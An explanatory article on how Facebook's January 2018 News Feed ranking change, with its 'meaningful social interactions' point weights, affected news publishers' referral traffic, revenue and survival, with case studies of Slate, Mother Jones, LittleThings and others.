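# How Facebook's 2018 News Feed change affected publishers: lost traffic, closures and pressure to provoke

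## How publishers came to depend on Facebook, and what changed in January 2018

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced a change to its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts each user sees on opening the site or app. Posts from friends, family and groups would rank higher, and posts from businesses, brands and the media would rank lower. Facebook called the goal "meaningful social interactions", which its staff shortened to MSI. Many news publishers had come to rely on the feed for readers. In the months that followed, several lost traffic, some closed, and Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. Facebook has altered the feed many times before and since. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) places the 2018 change in a series that includes later cuts to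 the civic content in users' feeds.

### From a post to a publisher's income

A publisher posts on Facebook through a Page, the type of account used by organisations. When it posts a link to an article, Facebook's ranking algorithm places the link higher or lower in each follower's feed by predicting how that person will respond to it and to the other available posts. Some users who see the link click through to the publisher's own website, where advertisements earn the publisher money. Users can also reshare the link, which puts it in front of friends who may not follow the Page.

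Organic reach is the number of people who see a post without the publisher paying to promote it. Engagement means the likes, other reactions, comments and shares the post receives on Facebook. Referral traffic means visits to the publisher's site from links on other sites, such as Facebook. For an outlet funded by advertising, the income from a post is roughly its reach, times the share of viewers who click, times the advertising income per visit. If Facebook halves the reach and nothing else changes, the income halves. Engagement increases this income only indirectly, by raising reach.

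The online magazine Slate drew this distinction between engagement and referrals in June 2018, in a passage reproduced by the blog BoffoSocko. It said that a Facebook comment under a Slate story is welcome but does nothing for the site's finances. Engagement and referrals had generally moved together, and Facebook told Slate that they still did, but two social media professionals told the magazine that engagement now came with relatively less traffic. The link between traffic and money also varies by type of publisher. *Facebook Friends?* (Gruen and Townes, 2018), a study of nonprofit newsrooms, noted that these newsrooms use traffic mainly to gauge their social impact and attract foundation grants, so losing visits affects their income less directly than it affects the income of a publication that sells advertising.

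Facebook launched the News Feed in 2006 to show people what their friends had been doing, and added posts from organisations as it grew. At first, it ranked posts using simple rules. According to Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the 2010 formula combined a weight that engineers set by hand for each type of post with the user's closeness to the poster and the post's age. Machine learning later replaced most of the hand-set rules.

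*News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (2018), a short explainer by Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, lists four elements of ranking: the inventory of available posts, the signals about each one, the predictions of what the user will do, and a relevancy score. According to a later account by Facebook's engineers (Facebook, 2021), more than 1,000 posts were available to the average user each day. A lightweight model cut these to about 500, a heavier model scored and sorted them, and a final pass mixed the types of content so that, for example, several videos did not appear in a row. Publishers' links went through the same process and competed with posts such as the user's family photographs.

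### Growth from 2013

Facebook became a leading source of news readers within about two years, partly by its own choice. In December 2013 it announced a ranking update meant to show people more relevant news, and reported that its average referral traffic to media sites had risen by over 170% in the past year (Kacholia and Ji, 2013, *Helping You Find More News to Talk About*). Facebook's figures, quoted by Contently (2013), showed larger increases for some publishers, with referrals up 208% for Time and 855% for BuzzFeed between September 2012 and September 2013.

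Outside measurements also show referrals from Facebook rising. Parse.ly, a company that tracks traffic for hundreds of news sites, found that Facebook supplied 16% of page views in October 2013 and 26% in January 2014, as Journalism.co.uk reported in *Study: Facebook news referrals are 'gaining' on Google*. Parse.ly's analysts wrote in *How the Facebook News Feed Changes Have Affected Traffic to News Websites* that Facebook made it impossible to establish causation, but that they saw a very strong connection between the jump in referrals and the ranking changes. In July 2015 Facebook passed Google as the top source of referrals to Parse.ly's network, according to the company's *Facebook Continues to Beat Google in Sending Traffic to Top Publishers*.

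Large publishers depended on Facebook most. Chartbeat, another analytics firm, said that a third of the sites it measured got more visits from Facebook than from Google, as did about half of the largest fifth (Ingram, 2015, *Facebook has taken over from Google as a traffic source for news*). A few months later, Ingram wrote that some publishers got as much as 60% of their traffic from Facebook (2015, *Facebook and the Media Have an Increasingly Landlord-Tenant Style Relationship*).

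Publishers adapted their sites to these readers. Gruen and Townes describe how news organisations realised that most people now arrived at a single article and never saw the home page, and so added links to other stories at the bottom of each article. But publishers that relied on Facebook for most of their distribution could neither inspect nor negotiate the formula behind the feed. Parse.ly's chief technical officer, Andrew Montalenti, told Ingram that Facebook was almost as impenetrable as Google to anyone trying to learn why one article did well and another did not.

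Publishers' traffic from Facebook peaked about a year before the MSI announcement and was already falling when the announcement came. Slate received more than 85 million clicks from outside sites and apps in January 2017, 28 million of them from Facebook, according to a Slate article quoted in Memex's *Implications of Facebook's changed newsfeed curation algorithms*. Facebook's average share of publishers' traffic fell from 40% at the end of 2016 to 24% in December 2017, according to Parse.ly.

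### The announcements of 11 and 19 January 2018

Mosseri and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, each published a post on 11 January. Zuckerberg wrote that some news starts conversations on important issues, but that too often "reading news or getting a page update is just a passive experience", as Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"* (2018) reported. Mosseri wrote that space in the feed was limited, so showing more posts from friends and family meant showing fewer public posts, including those from publishers. Pages "may see their reach, video watch time and referral traffic decrease". He added that the falls could be biggest for Pages whose posts people generally did not react to or comment on, and that Pages whose posts prompted conversations between friends would be less affected.

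John Hegeman, a News Feed product manager, told the news agency AFP that, for example, a family video from a spouse would now outrank a snippet from a favourite restaurant, as reported in NDTV's *Facebook Updates News Feed to Make Friends a Priority*. Campbell Brown, who ran Facebook's news partnerships, emailed large publishers to say that the change would not affect stories shared between friends.

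On 19 January Facebook added a second set of changes. Mosseri (2018) wrote that there would be less news overall, and that Facebook would favour news from publications that users rated as trustworthy, news that people found informative, and local news. Zuckerberg said the same day that he expected news to fall from about 5% of the posts in users' feeds worldwide to about 4%, according to Fox Business' *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation*. That would cut news's share of the feed by about a fifth. These figures are worldwide averages, and the amount of news varied widely between users. In a survey that Nieman Lab had published the month before, half of the participants saw no news in the first ten posts of their feeds.

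Publishers got more detail at a Facebook webinar on 2 February. The audience specialist Ned Berke published his notes as *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers* (2018). Facebook said that interactions between two people would count for more than interactions between a person and a Page, and that shares would weigh heavily. The change affected only unpaid posts, so publishers could still pay to appear in the feed. Facebook also warned that Pages would drop in the ranking if they repeatedly used engagement bait, meaning posts that ask for likes, comments, tags or shares in order to rank higher. The presenters suggested articles that start conversations and live video, which they said drew six times as many interactions as ordinary video.

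### Two motives

Zuckerberg publicly justified the change on the grounds of users' well-being. He cited research that passively consuming content, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, according to internal documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* recounts how Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave a large collection of these documents to Congress and journalists later obtained copies. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal memos, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017,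 and that people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Employees feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. A data scientist admitted in 2020 that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the spread of video and other professional content was probably part of the cause.

The two motives point to the same remedy, but success would mean something different for each. An employee in an internal training video gave both, speaking of an "ethical duty" to users and then adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Tests in August 2018 showed that the fall in comments was slowing and the number of daily users was mostly improving, but in repeated surveys that summer many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Accounts conflict on whether the promised sacrifice, a drop in time spent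 on the platform, took place. Hagey and Horwitz found that it did. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article, cites an internal note from November 2019 saying that the time users spent looking at their feeds rose during 2018.

### The points

To pursue "meaningful" interaction Facebook had to count it. Its staff built the first version of the measure in just over a month at the end of 2017, Metz reports, using surveys of more than 69,000 people in five countries together with internal experiments. For the first half of 2018 they settled on these values:

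| Interaction with a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed only five different tokens, which are roughly words, to count as "significant", and a message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. A short insult therefore counted as much as a short thank-you. Facebook then adjusted the total for the relationship between the people involved, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A spokeswoman told CNN that none of this was a "sea change", since the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

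An invented example, leaving out the multipliers, shows the effect of these values. Post A is a pleasant article that gets 2,000 likes and 20 significant comments, so it scores 2,000 + (20 × 30) = 2,600 points. Post B starts an argument and gets 300 likes, 100 angry reactions and 200 significant comments, so it scores 300 + (100 × 5) + (200 × 30) = 6,800 points. Post B scores more than two and a half times as high as Post A, despite drawing 600 interactions to Post A's 2,020. Only 500 of its points come from angry reactions, while 6,000 come from comments, which counted the same whether the commenters were pleased or furious.

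Hagey and Horwitz describe these points as a system for measuring the success of the change. Staff could add them up only after people had interacted with a post, but the feed has to put posts in order before that, so ranking relied on predictions. Narayanan reconstructed the method from leaked documents and Facebook's public descriptions. For each user and each post, a model estimated the probability of a like, a comment, a reshare and other interactions. The algorithm multiplied each probability by the weight for that interaction, added the results, and adjusted the sum for how close the user was to the poster. With the weights above, a 1% chance of a significant comment adds 0.3 to a post's score, while a 20% chance of a like adds 0.2. Another signal, downstream MSI, ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it.

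The change reduced publishers' control in two ways. Posts from friends and family moved up, leaving less room for publishers' posts, so a publisher could expect lower reach even if its articles were as popular as ever. In the remaining space, the ranking now favoured posts that people would argue about or share over posts they would read and perhaps like. A publisher could do little about the smaller space, but it could change what it posted to suit the new ranking. Even then the benefit was uncertain, because the reported point values include nothing for a click through to an article. Post A would still score 2,600 even if it had sent ten times as many readers to its publisher's site as Post B.

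## How much traffic publishers lost, and how much the change caused

Publishers rarely disclose how many visits Facebook sends them, so the best-known figures come from a few outlets that published theirs. Their losses were steep, but much of the decline at Slate, the most cited case, came before 2018. Larger samples show a smaller average fall after the January announcement, though results varied widely between publishers.

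### Publishers that disclosed their figures

Using Slate's own referral data, Slate writer Oremus (2018) showed in *The Great Facebook Crash* that the magazine's monthly visits from Facebook fell 87%, from 28.33 million in January 2017 to 3.63 million in May 2018. The steepest drops came in mid-2017, late 2017 and early 2018. The political blog HotAir (2018) quoted Oremus as saying that the traffic had fallen by more than 55% in 2018 alone, which implies about 8 million visits a month at the start of the year. By that estimate, Slate had lost about 20 million of the 24.7 million monthly visits before 2018 began.

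Slate's editor, Julia Turner, declined to say how much advertising income the site lost along with the visits. *The Great Facebook Crash* estimates from typical advertising rates that losing 15 million visits a month would cost roughly $1 million a year, or about half a cent per visit.

Josh Marshall, who runs the political news site Talking Points Memo, responded with his own site's numbers in *How Facebook Punked and then Gut Punched the News Biz*. The site's Facebook referrals also fell from early 2017, but Marshall called the loss a "bump in the road". He estimated that social networks had never supplied more than about 10% of its page views for any significant period. They sent it roughly as many visits in spring 2018 as in spring 2015, but Facebook went from sending about five times as many as Twitter to sending fewer than half as many.

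The nonprofit magazine Mother Jones (2020) reported that its average traffic from Facebook was 37% lower in the six months after the change than in the six months before. Its editor-in-chief, Clara Jeffery, put the cost at $400,000 to $600,000 a year. Gizmodo Australia reported two other statements from the magazine that fit the lower end of that range. The magazine's editors wrote in 2019 that it had lost at least $600,000 over 18 months, or at least $400,000 a year, and its chief executive, Monika Bauerlein, also gave a figure of about $400,000 a year.

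Figures from the measurement firm Comscore cover more publishers, but they count visits from every source, including search engines and direct visits. Hagey and Horwitz used them to compare the first half of 2018 with the previous six months. Total traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of traffic, so much of its loss probably came from Facebook. For the other three, the totals cannot show how much of the fall came from Facebook.

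### Larger samples

The first broad measurements came in February 2018, when Chartbeat, which tracked around 50,000 publishers, said that traffic from Facebook had fallen by 6% since the beginning of January, after falling 15% during 2017. Digiday's *As promised, Facebook traffic to news publishers declines again, post news-feed change* compared this with the 20% drop implied by Zuckerberg's forecast for news in the feed.

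Digiday also obtained two smaller datasets, in which results varied by type of publisher. The lifestyle publisher PopSugar, which monitored 700 publishers, found Facebook traffic flat overall but down 14% for major news outlets. True Anthem, a company that distributes publishers' posts, measured reach on Facebook rather than visits to websites. Among its several hundred clients, reach fell by 11.3% for digital-only publishers and rose by 25.8% for local news. Sites built on viral posts did worst. Digiday later reported, using data from the analytics firm Jumpshot, that one such site, Distractify, had 84% less traffic in February 2018 than a year earlier, mostly because of lost Facebook referrals.

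Gruen and Townes had better data on a much smaller group. They took visitor counts from the Google Analytics accounts of eight nonprofit newsrooms, including ProPublica and The Marshall Project, for the three months before and after the change. The number of users arriving from Facebook fell by about 30% or more at three newsrooms and by about 10% at two, and rose at the other three. The median change was a fall of about 11%. One newsroom gained 54%, but a major national story on its subject broke after the change and raised its traffic from nearly every source. Total users grew at seven of the eight, usually in part because more people came from search engines.

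Gruen and Townes suggest that these newsrooms suffered less than Slate because readers, rather than the newsrooms' own Pages, may have posted most of the links to their articles. The new ranking favoured posts by friends, so it could even have helped those links. They did not have the data to test this.

Researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism studied twelve newspapers and broadcasters in six European countries. Outlets do not publish their reach or referrals, so the researchers counted reactions, comments and shares on Facebook in the 12 weeks before and after 11 January. These interactions fell by 9.4% on average. They fell by almost a third at two French outlets, the newspaper Le Monde and the broadcaster LCI. LCI's online editor said it had also lost 30% of its Facebook traffic. At The Times of London, interactions and referrals both rose even though its reach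 fell.

The Times sells subscriptions, and its head of audience development told the researchers that this gave it "resilience against these platform changes". Editors at other subscription titles said much the same. A newspaper funded by subscribers loses less income when casual readers stop arriving, but some of these titles still had fewer interactions after the change.

*The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution* (Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe, 2021), an Australian study, examined 2,082,804 Facebook posts by 32 news outlets between 2014 and 2020. It scored each outlet's engagement against its own level in early 2017, leaving out the quarter of posts with the most engagement and the quarter with the least so that a few viral posts would not distort the result. Engagement had been declining since 2016, and reactions and comments did not suddenly collapse in 2018. By November 2020,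 the score for shares was 15% of its level six years earlier.

Bailo and colleagues estimate that Facebook's share of visits to "social news" sites, such as BuzzFeed Australia and Junkee, fell from almost 40% to 20% between October 2017 and March 2018. Print and public-service outlets also lost Facebook traffic, but Facebook had supplied only about 10% of their visits. Engagement with the two public broadcasters rose after the change. Bailo and colleagues think Facebook's new preference for trusted sources may have helped the broadcasters, but make no causal claim about any of these trends.

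### How much of the loss the change caused

A comparison of traffic before and after January 2018 also reflects trends that had already begun. In *Facebook declines, Google grows as battle for news audiences continues*, Parse.ly reported that Facebook referrals to about 600 publishers fell by 25% between February and October 2017. One in five of these publishers lost at least half of their Facebook traffic, while a third gained. If Mother Jones had kept losing visits at the sample's average rate, its second six-month average would have been about 19% lower than its first even without the News Feed change. That is about half of the 37% drop it reported. This calculation is only an illustration, because the magazine's own trend before the change may have been different.

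Facebook's policies may also explain part of the earlier decline. In June 2016 it announced that it would prioritize posts from friends and family, and it acknowledged to Oremus that the effects had probably compounded over time. *Facebook Traffic to U.S. News Sites Has Fallen by Double Digits* (Ingram, 2016) reported even earlier losses, citing the analytics firm SimilarWeb, which found double-digit declines at some top news publishers in the second quarter of 2016. The January 2018 change extended an existing policy, so its effect is hard to separate from the delayed effects of earlier steps.

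Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, tried to isolate it by using Twitter as a comparison. If the public had simply grown tired of news, referrals from both networks should have fallen. If Facebook's ranking was responsible, only Facebook's should have. The two economists took data on 136 news sites, Slate and Breitbart among them, from Comscore's panel of more than two million American internet users. They covered October 2017 to March 2018 and estimated this ratio:

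(Facebook referrals after ÷ Facebook referrals before) ÷ (Twitter referrals after ÷ Twitter referrals before)

A value of 1 means Facebook referrals changed by the same proportion as Twitter referrals, and 0.8 means they fell 20% relative to Twitter's. The estimate for the friends-and-family change was 0.96, a 4% relative fall that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chiou and Tucker conclude that the change had no measurable effect on referrals to news sites.

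This is good evidence against a general collapse, but it does not rule out a substantial loss. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 19% fall to a 14% rise, so the data are compatible with a drop close to the one Zuckerberg's forecast implied. The period after the change is also short. The economists inferred that Facebook introduced the change on 29 January, so they treated January as "before" and only February and March as "after". If Facebook had started earlier or was still phasing the change in, the estimate would be too small. An NBC executive told Digiday in February that Facebook had said the rollout was not finished.

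Chiou and Tucker did find signs of an effect from a less famous change, Facebook's demotion of engagement bait, which began on 18 December 2017. Referrals then fell by 14% relative to Twitter's, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. (The paper also gives the figure as 24% because of a subtraction error.) The loss was concentrated in the newest quarter of the sites, where the estimates imply a fall of about 37%. Sites skilled at attracting search traffic seem to have recovered by January. The two announcements came less than a month apart, so a young publisher that compared its traffic in autumn 2017 and spring 2018 could easily have blamed the January change for losses that began in December.

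Other explanations account for only part of the decline. Slate's figures start in January 2017, when Donald Trump took office and demand for political news was unusually high. Oremus accepted that readers' fatigue may have contributed to the fall. Parse.ly doubted that people had lost interest in the sites it tracked, because Google was sending those sites more visits over the same months. But that increase may not have come entirely from readers' interest, since Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Overtakes Facebook In Referral Traffic* (2017) attributed part of it to AMP, Google's format for fast-loading mobile pages.

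A Facebook representative gave Oremus a different explanation for Slate's decline, saying its reach had dipped in early 2018 after Facebook banned Pages from accepting money to share content they had not created. Slate had been paying a company, the Social Edge, to circulate its articles through celebrities' Pages, including the actor George Takei's. The ban may well have reduced Slate's traffic, but it cannot fully explain the wider decline. Talking Points Memo had never bought traffic and did little more on Facebook than post its stories, yet its referrals also fell, with an especially sharp drop in February 2018.

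Publishers also changed how much they posted. NBC News and MSNBC lost 20–25% of their Facebook traffic in each quarter of 2017, but they were posting less at the time. In the Reuters Institute's sample, Le Monde, LCI and the German broadcaster n-tv posted less after the change and received fewer interactions, while three outlets that posted more received more. Posting less may have reduced interactions, or poor results may have led editors to post less. The Finnish tabloid Iltalehti kept its posting the same to see the effect of the new ranking, and its interactions fell. This comparison isolates the effect of the ranking better than most, but it covers only one newspaper.

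These results suggest that the average news site lost between very little and a fifth of its Facebook referrals in the first months. Some publishers could have lost much more, especially young ones and those that had built their audience on Facebook.

### The allegation that Facebook protected conservative sites

Mother Jones came to believe that its own loss was deliberate. In October 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Facebook's policy executives had worried in late 2017 about how the planned changes would affect right-leaning sites such as the Daily Wire. According to the report, engineers then redesigned the changes so that left-leaning sites, including Mother Jones, would lose more traffic than originally planned, and Zuckerberg approved the new version. Mother Jones' *Now We Know Facebook Made Changes to Show You Less News* (2020)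 quotes the Journal's passage.

The magazine then gave accounts from former Facebook employees. One said tests had shown that the first version took a "huge chunk" out of Breitbart, the Daily Wire and two other conservative sites. A person who had seen slides prepared for executives said they contained bar graphs of how much reach particular publishers would gain or lose under the second version, with Mother Jones among the losers and the Daily Wire among the winners.

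Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied, "We did not make changes with the intent of impacting individual publishers." He added that many teams had reviewed the updates to make sure Facebook could explain the reasons for them to all publishers. He would not comment on the slides. His denial of intent leaves open whether executives knew how the changes would affect particular outlets.

The traffic figures are not enough to determine whether a political adjustment caused Mother Jones's 37% fall. The losses at LCI and at the three worst-hit newsrooms in Gruen and Townes's sample were not far from that, so the magazine could have lost as much without any such adjustment. Mother Jones also wrote that Breitbart and the Daily Wire continued to thrive, and cited data showing that engagement with right-wing sites had held up or risen. But Comscore recorded a 46% fall in Breitbart's total traffic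 in the first half of 2018. The Daily Wire's co-chief executive, Jeremy Boreing, said that his site had an unexplained decline in October 2017, began to recover in December and saw nothing "pronounced" as a result of the January changes.

Conservatives made the opposite accusation. Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Trump's 2016 campaign, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook's talk of a healthier platform was a pretext for reducing the spread of conservative and pro-Trump video. Mother Jones has the stronger case, because former employees described specific tests and slides. But they are anonymous, the magazine has an interest in the outcome, and Facebook has not released the forecasts that could confirm or refute their account.

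### Referrals after 2018

Facebook's importance to publishers continued to decline, although the usual measure, its share of referral traffic, exaggerates the fall. Majid (2023), in *As Reach warns of traffic slowdown*, used Chartbeat data on 1,350 publishers around the world. Facebook supplied 27% of the page views that reached them from search engines, social networks and other sites in January 2018, and 11% in April 2023. Monthly page views from Facebook fell by only a quarter, from 2 billion to 1.5 billion. The share fell faster because visits from other sources grew.

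Small publishers fared far worse than that total suggests. Between the start of 2018 and April 2023, Facebook traffic fell by 98% among the 486 sites with fewer than 10,000 page views a day, and by 24% among sites with more than 100,000.

A second steep fall came in 2023. Press Gazette figures for nearly 800 sites, quoted by the trade blog Magazine Manager, show Facebook referrals dropping from 1.3 billion in March 2018 to 561 million in March 2024. Referrals fell by only about 14% over the first five years, then by half in the year to March 2024. The figures start two months after the MSI announcement, so they miss any immediate loss, but they show that most of the later decline had a more recent cause. Publishing executives said in Digiday's article *Publishers reckon with declining Facebook referral traffic* that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had blamed a "bug" in a ranking change made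 in May 2023. Meta had told them to expect a recovery within months, but nearly four months later they were still feeling the effects.

Engagement with news had begun to fall before that. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* examines more than five million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to their posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, a much larger change than the one in 2018. The organisations had not cut back their posting, and reactions to 21 non-news Pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose in the same period. This suggests that the cause was how Facebook ranked news rather than a general loss of interest in Facebook. The fall in reactions does not show an equal loss of readers, and monthly visitor numbers stayed fairly stable at the outlets for which the researchers had data.

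In January 2025 Meta stopped demoting civic content, and engagement recovered quickly. Maher reports in *Facebook Engagement Jumps for Media, But Monetization Is Elusive (for now)* that the analytics firm NewsWhip found 50 large publishers received 200% more likes, comments and shares in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before. Visits did not keep pace, and publishers including The Boston Globe and Dow Jones told Maher's outlet that their Facebook traffic was unchanged or lower. By November 2025, Facebook referrals were up 9% from a year earlier, while referrals from Google search were down 33%, according to Chartbeat data reported by Press Gazette.

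## Why some publishers that relied on Facebook closed or cut staff

A healthy company would rarely close because it lost a fifth of its Facebook referrals. LittleThings, the site most often said to have closed because of the 2018 change, reported losing three-quarters of its unpaid traffic, and it had almost no other way to reach its audience. The link to Facebook's ranking change is weaker for other companies that closed sites or cut jobs that spring.

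### LittleThings

LittleThings started in 2014 as the blog of an online pet-supplies shop. It published uplifting stories and videos, mainly for women over 30 in the middle of the United States. Within three years it had more than 50 million visitors a month, according to Digiday's *Live by the algorithm, die by the algorithm*. It had over 12 million Facebook followers, and Facebook featured it in its case studies.

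Joe Speiser, the founder and chief executive of LittleThings, publicly committed the company to Facebook. "As long as you constantly pivot within the Facebook ecosystem, you'll be fine," he said on a Digiday podcast in May 2016. For a while he was right. When Facebook demoted clickbait that summer, LittleThings rewrote its headlines to reveal more of each story. It moved into bigger offices with a Facebook Live studio when Facebook promoted live video, and in 2017 it doubled its budget to make 13 shows.

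Its attempts to diversify came late and earned little. It put its shows on Amazon, Apple TV and Roku, but too few people watched them. It also tried search, Instagram and Pinterest. It hired 30 people to sell advertising directly to brands, yet in 2017 more than 90% of its revenue still came from programmatic advertising, which is sold by software. That revenue fell when visits fell.

Speiser and LittleThings' president, Gretchen Tibbits, described the company's end in a memo to staff, which Business Insider reproduced in *Facebook's algorithm has wiped out a once-flourishing digital publisher*. The company had recovered from "especially large setbacks" in August 2017 by adding new sources of revenue. In November it began looking for a buyer that could bring other traffic and income, and by early February it had several offers. Then the News Feed change cut its organic and "influencer" traffic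 by over 75%. The bidders withdrew, and the company risked breaching the terms of its bank loans. Speiser and Tibbits told their roughly 100 employees on 27 February 2018 that LittleThings was closing. Its hosts presented a tearful last live show the next morning (Wang, 2018), and the site announced its last post that day, so some accounts date the closure to 28 February.

The 75% is the company's own figure and covers only part of the site's traffic, although MediaPost's *Conservative Site Rare.us To Shutter, Couldn't Survive Facebook's Algorithm Changes* reported it as a drop in all traffic. The memo also did not separate organic from influencer traffic. If LittleThings, like Slate, was paying popular Pages to share its links, some of the loss may have come from Facebook's ban on that practice rather than from the new ranking.

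LittleThings was also weak before the change. Tibbits said in Digiday's *LittleThings shuts down, a casualty of Facebook news feed change* that its audience, as measured by Comscore, had fallen to 40 million from 58 million the previous May. It had grown without venture capital, so it had little cash in reserve, and advertisers spend less in the first quarter. Advertising buyers disagreed about why it closed. Kerry Perse of the media agency OMD called the algorithm change "100 percent the reason", while Steve Carbone of MediaCom thought competition from more established lifestyle titles was the bigger problem.

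The failed sale is the best evidence that Facebook's change at least determined when the company closed. If the memo is accurate, buyers were still willing to buy the company after its bad summer and withdrew only when its traffic collapsed. But the executives had an obvious reason to blame Facebook, and the bidders have not given their account.

RockYou, a mobile gaming company moving into publishing, bought the LittleThings name in April 2018 and hired 25 of the former staff, according to Business Insider's *LittleThings is coming back*. Digiday reported that the relaunched site had 17.6 million American visitors in June, after RockYou moved writers over from its other sites. RockYou approved new shows only for short runs and dropped continuing big-budget series. The brand could still draw a large audience after the ranking change, but RockYou did not try to use it to support the old company's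 costs. By 2020 LittleThings belonged to Wild Sky Media, which was sold that year, according to Progress Partners (2020), the firm that advised on the deal.

### The arithmetic of dependence

An invented example shows why the same cut can close one publisher and spare another. Two sites each get 10 million visits a month and earn $10 per thousand visits, so each has $100,000 in monthly revenue. Each has monthly costs of $85,000, leaving a $15,000 profit. Site A gets 80% of its visits from Facebook and Site B gets 10%. Both then lose 75% of their Facebook visits.

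| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook visits before the cut | 8 million | 1 million |
| Visits lost | 6 million | 0.75 million |
| Visits remaining, from all sources | 4 million | 9.25 million |
| Revenue | $40,000 | $92,500 |
| Costs | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| Monthly result | $45,000 loss | $7,500 profit |

If costs stay the same, a site starts losing money when Facebook's share of its visits, multiplied by the fraction of those visits it loses, exceeds its profit margin. A site with a 15% margin that loses 75% of its Facebook visits therefore loses money if more than 20% of its visits came from Facebook. If sites lose only 20% of their Facebook visits, that threshold rises to 75%, and even Site A loses just $1,000 a month.

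Thin margins therefore matter most for sites near the threshold. If Site A's costs had been $70,000, its original profit would have doubled, but the 75% drop would still have left it losing $30,000 a month. With its actual costs, it would have to cut spending by more than half to break even. A publisher can quickly cancel a show or dismiss freelancers, but it still owes rent and loan payments.

The example also understates the damage to a publisher that buys some of its traffic, because it assumes that every visit is equally profitable. If a visit brings in one cent of advertising revenue and costs 0.8 cents to buy, the publisher keeps 0.2 cents, while it keeps the full cent from an unpaid visit. Speiser and Tibbits called organic traffic their "highest margin business", so LittleThings lost its most profitable visits.

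Viral publishers varied in how much they depended on Facebook, as figures for two of them in Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook* show. Between January and February 2018, the rate of interactions on Facebook posts fell by 50% at 9gag, a humour site, and by 32% at Viral Thread. But 9gag got only 12% of its desktop traffic from Facebook, while Viral Thread got 85%. If visits had fallen in proportion to interactions, which they may not have done, 9gag would have lost about 6% of its desktop traffic and Viral Thread about 27%.

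### Other closures and layoffs linked to the change

CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned analytics tool, showed that interactions fell sharply after the January announcement at several other viral publishers, including ViralNova, Bored Panda, Diply and Distractify. Distractify's visits were already 78% lower in January than a year earlier, and Jumpshot found they were 84% lower in February.

Judging by the January figure, most of this loss probably came before the new ranking, which Chiou and Tucker estimate took effect at the end of that month. Over the previous two years, Facebook had demoted clickbait and prioritized friends' posts, and viral sites were an obvious target of both policies.

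Rare, a conservative site that Cox Media Group launched in 2013, closed at the end of March 2018. It had 2.3 million Facebook fans, but its monthly visitors had fallen from a peak of about 22.5 million in 2014 to 5.5 million in February 2018. Axios' *Rare, Cox Media's Facebook-driven conservative site, is shutting down* (2018) described the closure as another case of a viral site failing after Facebook's announcement. In *Another news site that relied on Facebook shuts down*, Ingram (2018) wrote that the company attributed the closure to a collapse in traffic, but the only statement he quoted, from Rare's editor Jack Hunter, gave no reason. MediaPost reported that when a reader asked Hunter why the site was closing, he called it a "high up corporate decision that affected a number of outlets, not just Rare".

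Cox's other cuts support Hunter's account. Axios (2018) reported that in May Cox ended Diehards, a college sports hub it had launched the previous September, and shut down two of the hub's three sites, citing "extremely challenging" business dynamics. The Spectator offered another explanation, that Rare had bet on a surge of public interest in libertarian politics that was always a fantasy. Facebook may well have caused much of Rare's audience loss, but the visitor figures span four years and cannot show how much the site lost after January 2018.

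On 21 February 2018 Vox Media, which owned The Verge and SB Nation, announced about 50 layoffs, or 5% of its staff, mostly among people making video for social networks. In a memo, its chief executive, Jim Bankoff, cited "industry changes over the past few months" but, as Awful Announcing pointed out, did not mention Facebook by name. He wrote that the videos were beating their audience targets but would not be "viable audience or revenue growth drivers" compared with the company's other investments.

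Bankoff had been more explicit a week earlier, when he told an industry event that Vox Media would publish less directly on Facebook because of its "unreliable monetization and promotion" (Nieman Lab, 2018). The ranking change could explain the unreliable promotion. The monetization problem was older. Publishers had built up video teams to suit Facebook's priorities, but the promised advertising income had mostly not arrived. People watched these videos on Facebook itself, so even a popular one might bring Vox Media little money.

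The wider advertising market was also weak. BuzzFeed and Vice had missed their 2017 revenue targets and laid off staff before the change took effect. Vox Media had met its targets, according to Adweek, so it was probably dropping an unpromising line of business rather than struggling to survive. The ranking change gave it another reason to drop that business.

### Finding readers elsewhere

Publishers that got through 2018 more easily usually had ways to reach readers other than Facebook. Schmidt (2018) reported Chartbeat data showing that visits from Google search and direct visits had been rising since October 2017. By May 2018, more mobile readers went directly to news sites' home and section pages than came from Facebook. Article suggestions in Google's Chrome browser had also become the fourth-largest source of referrals, after traffic from them grew by 2,100% in 2017.

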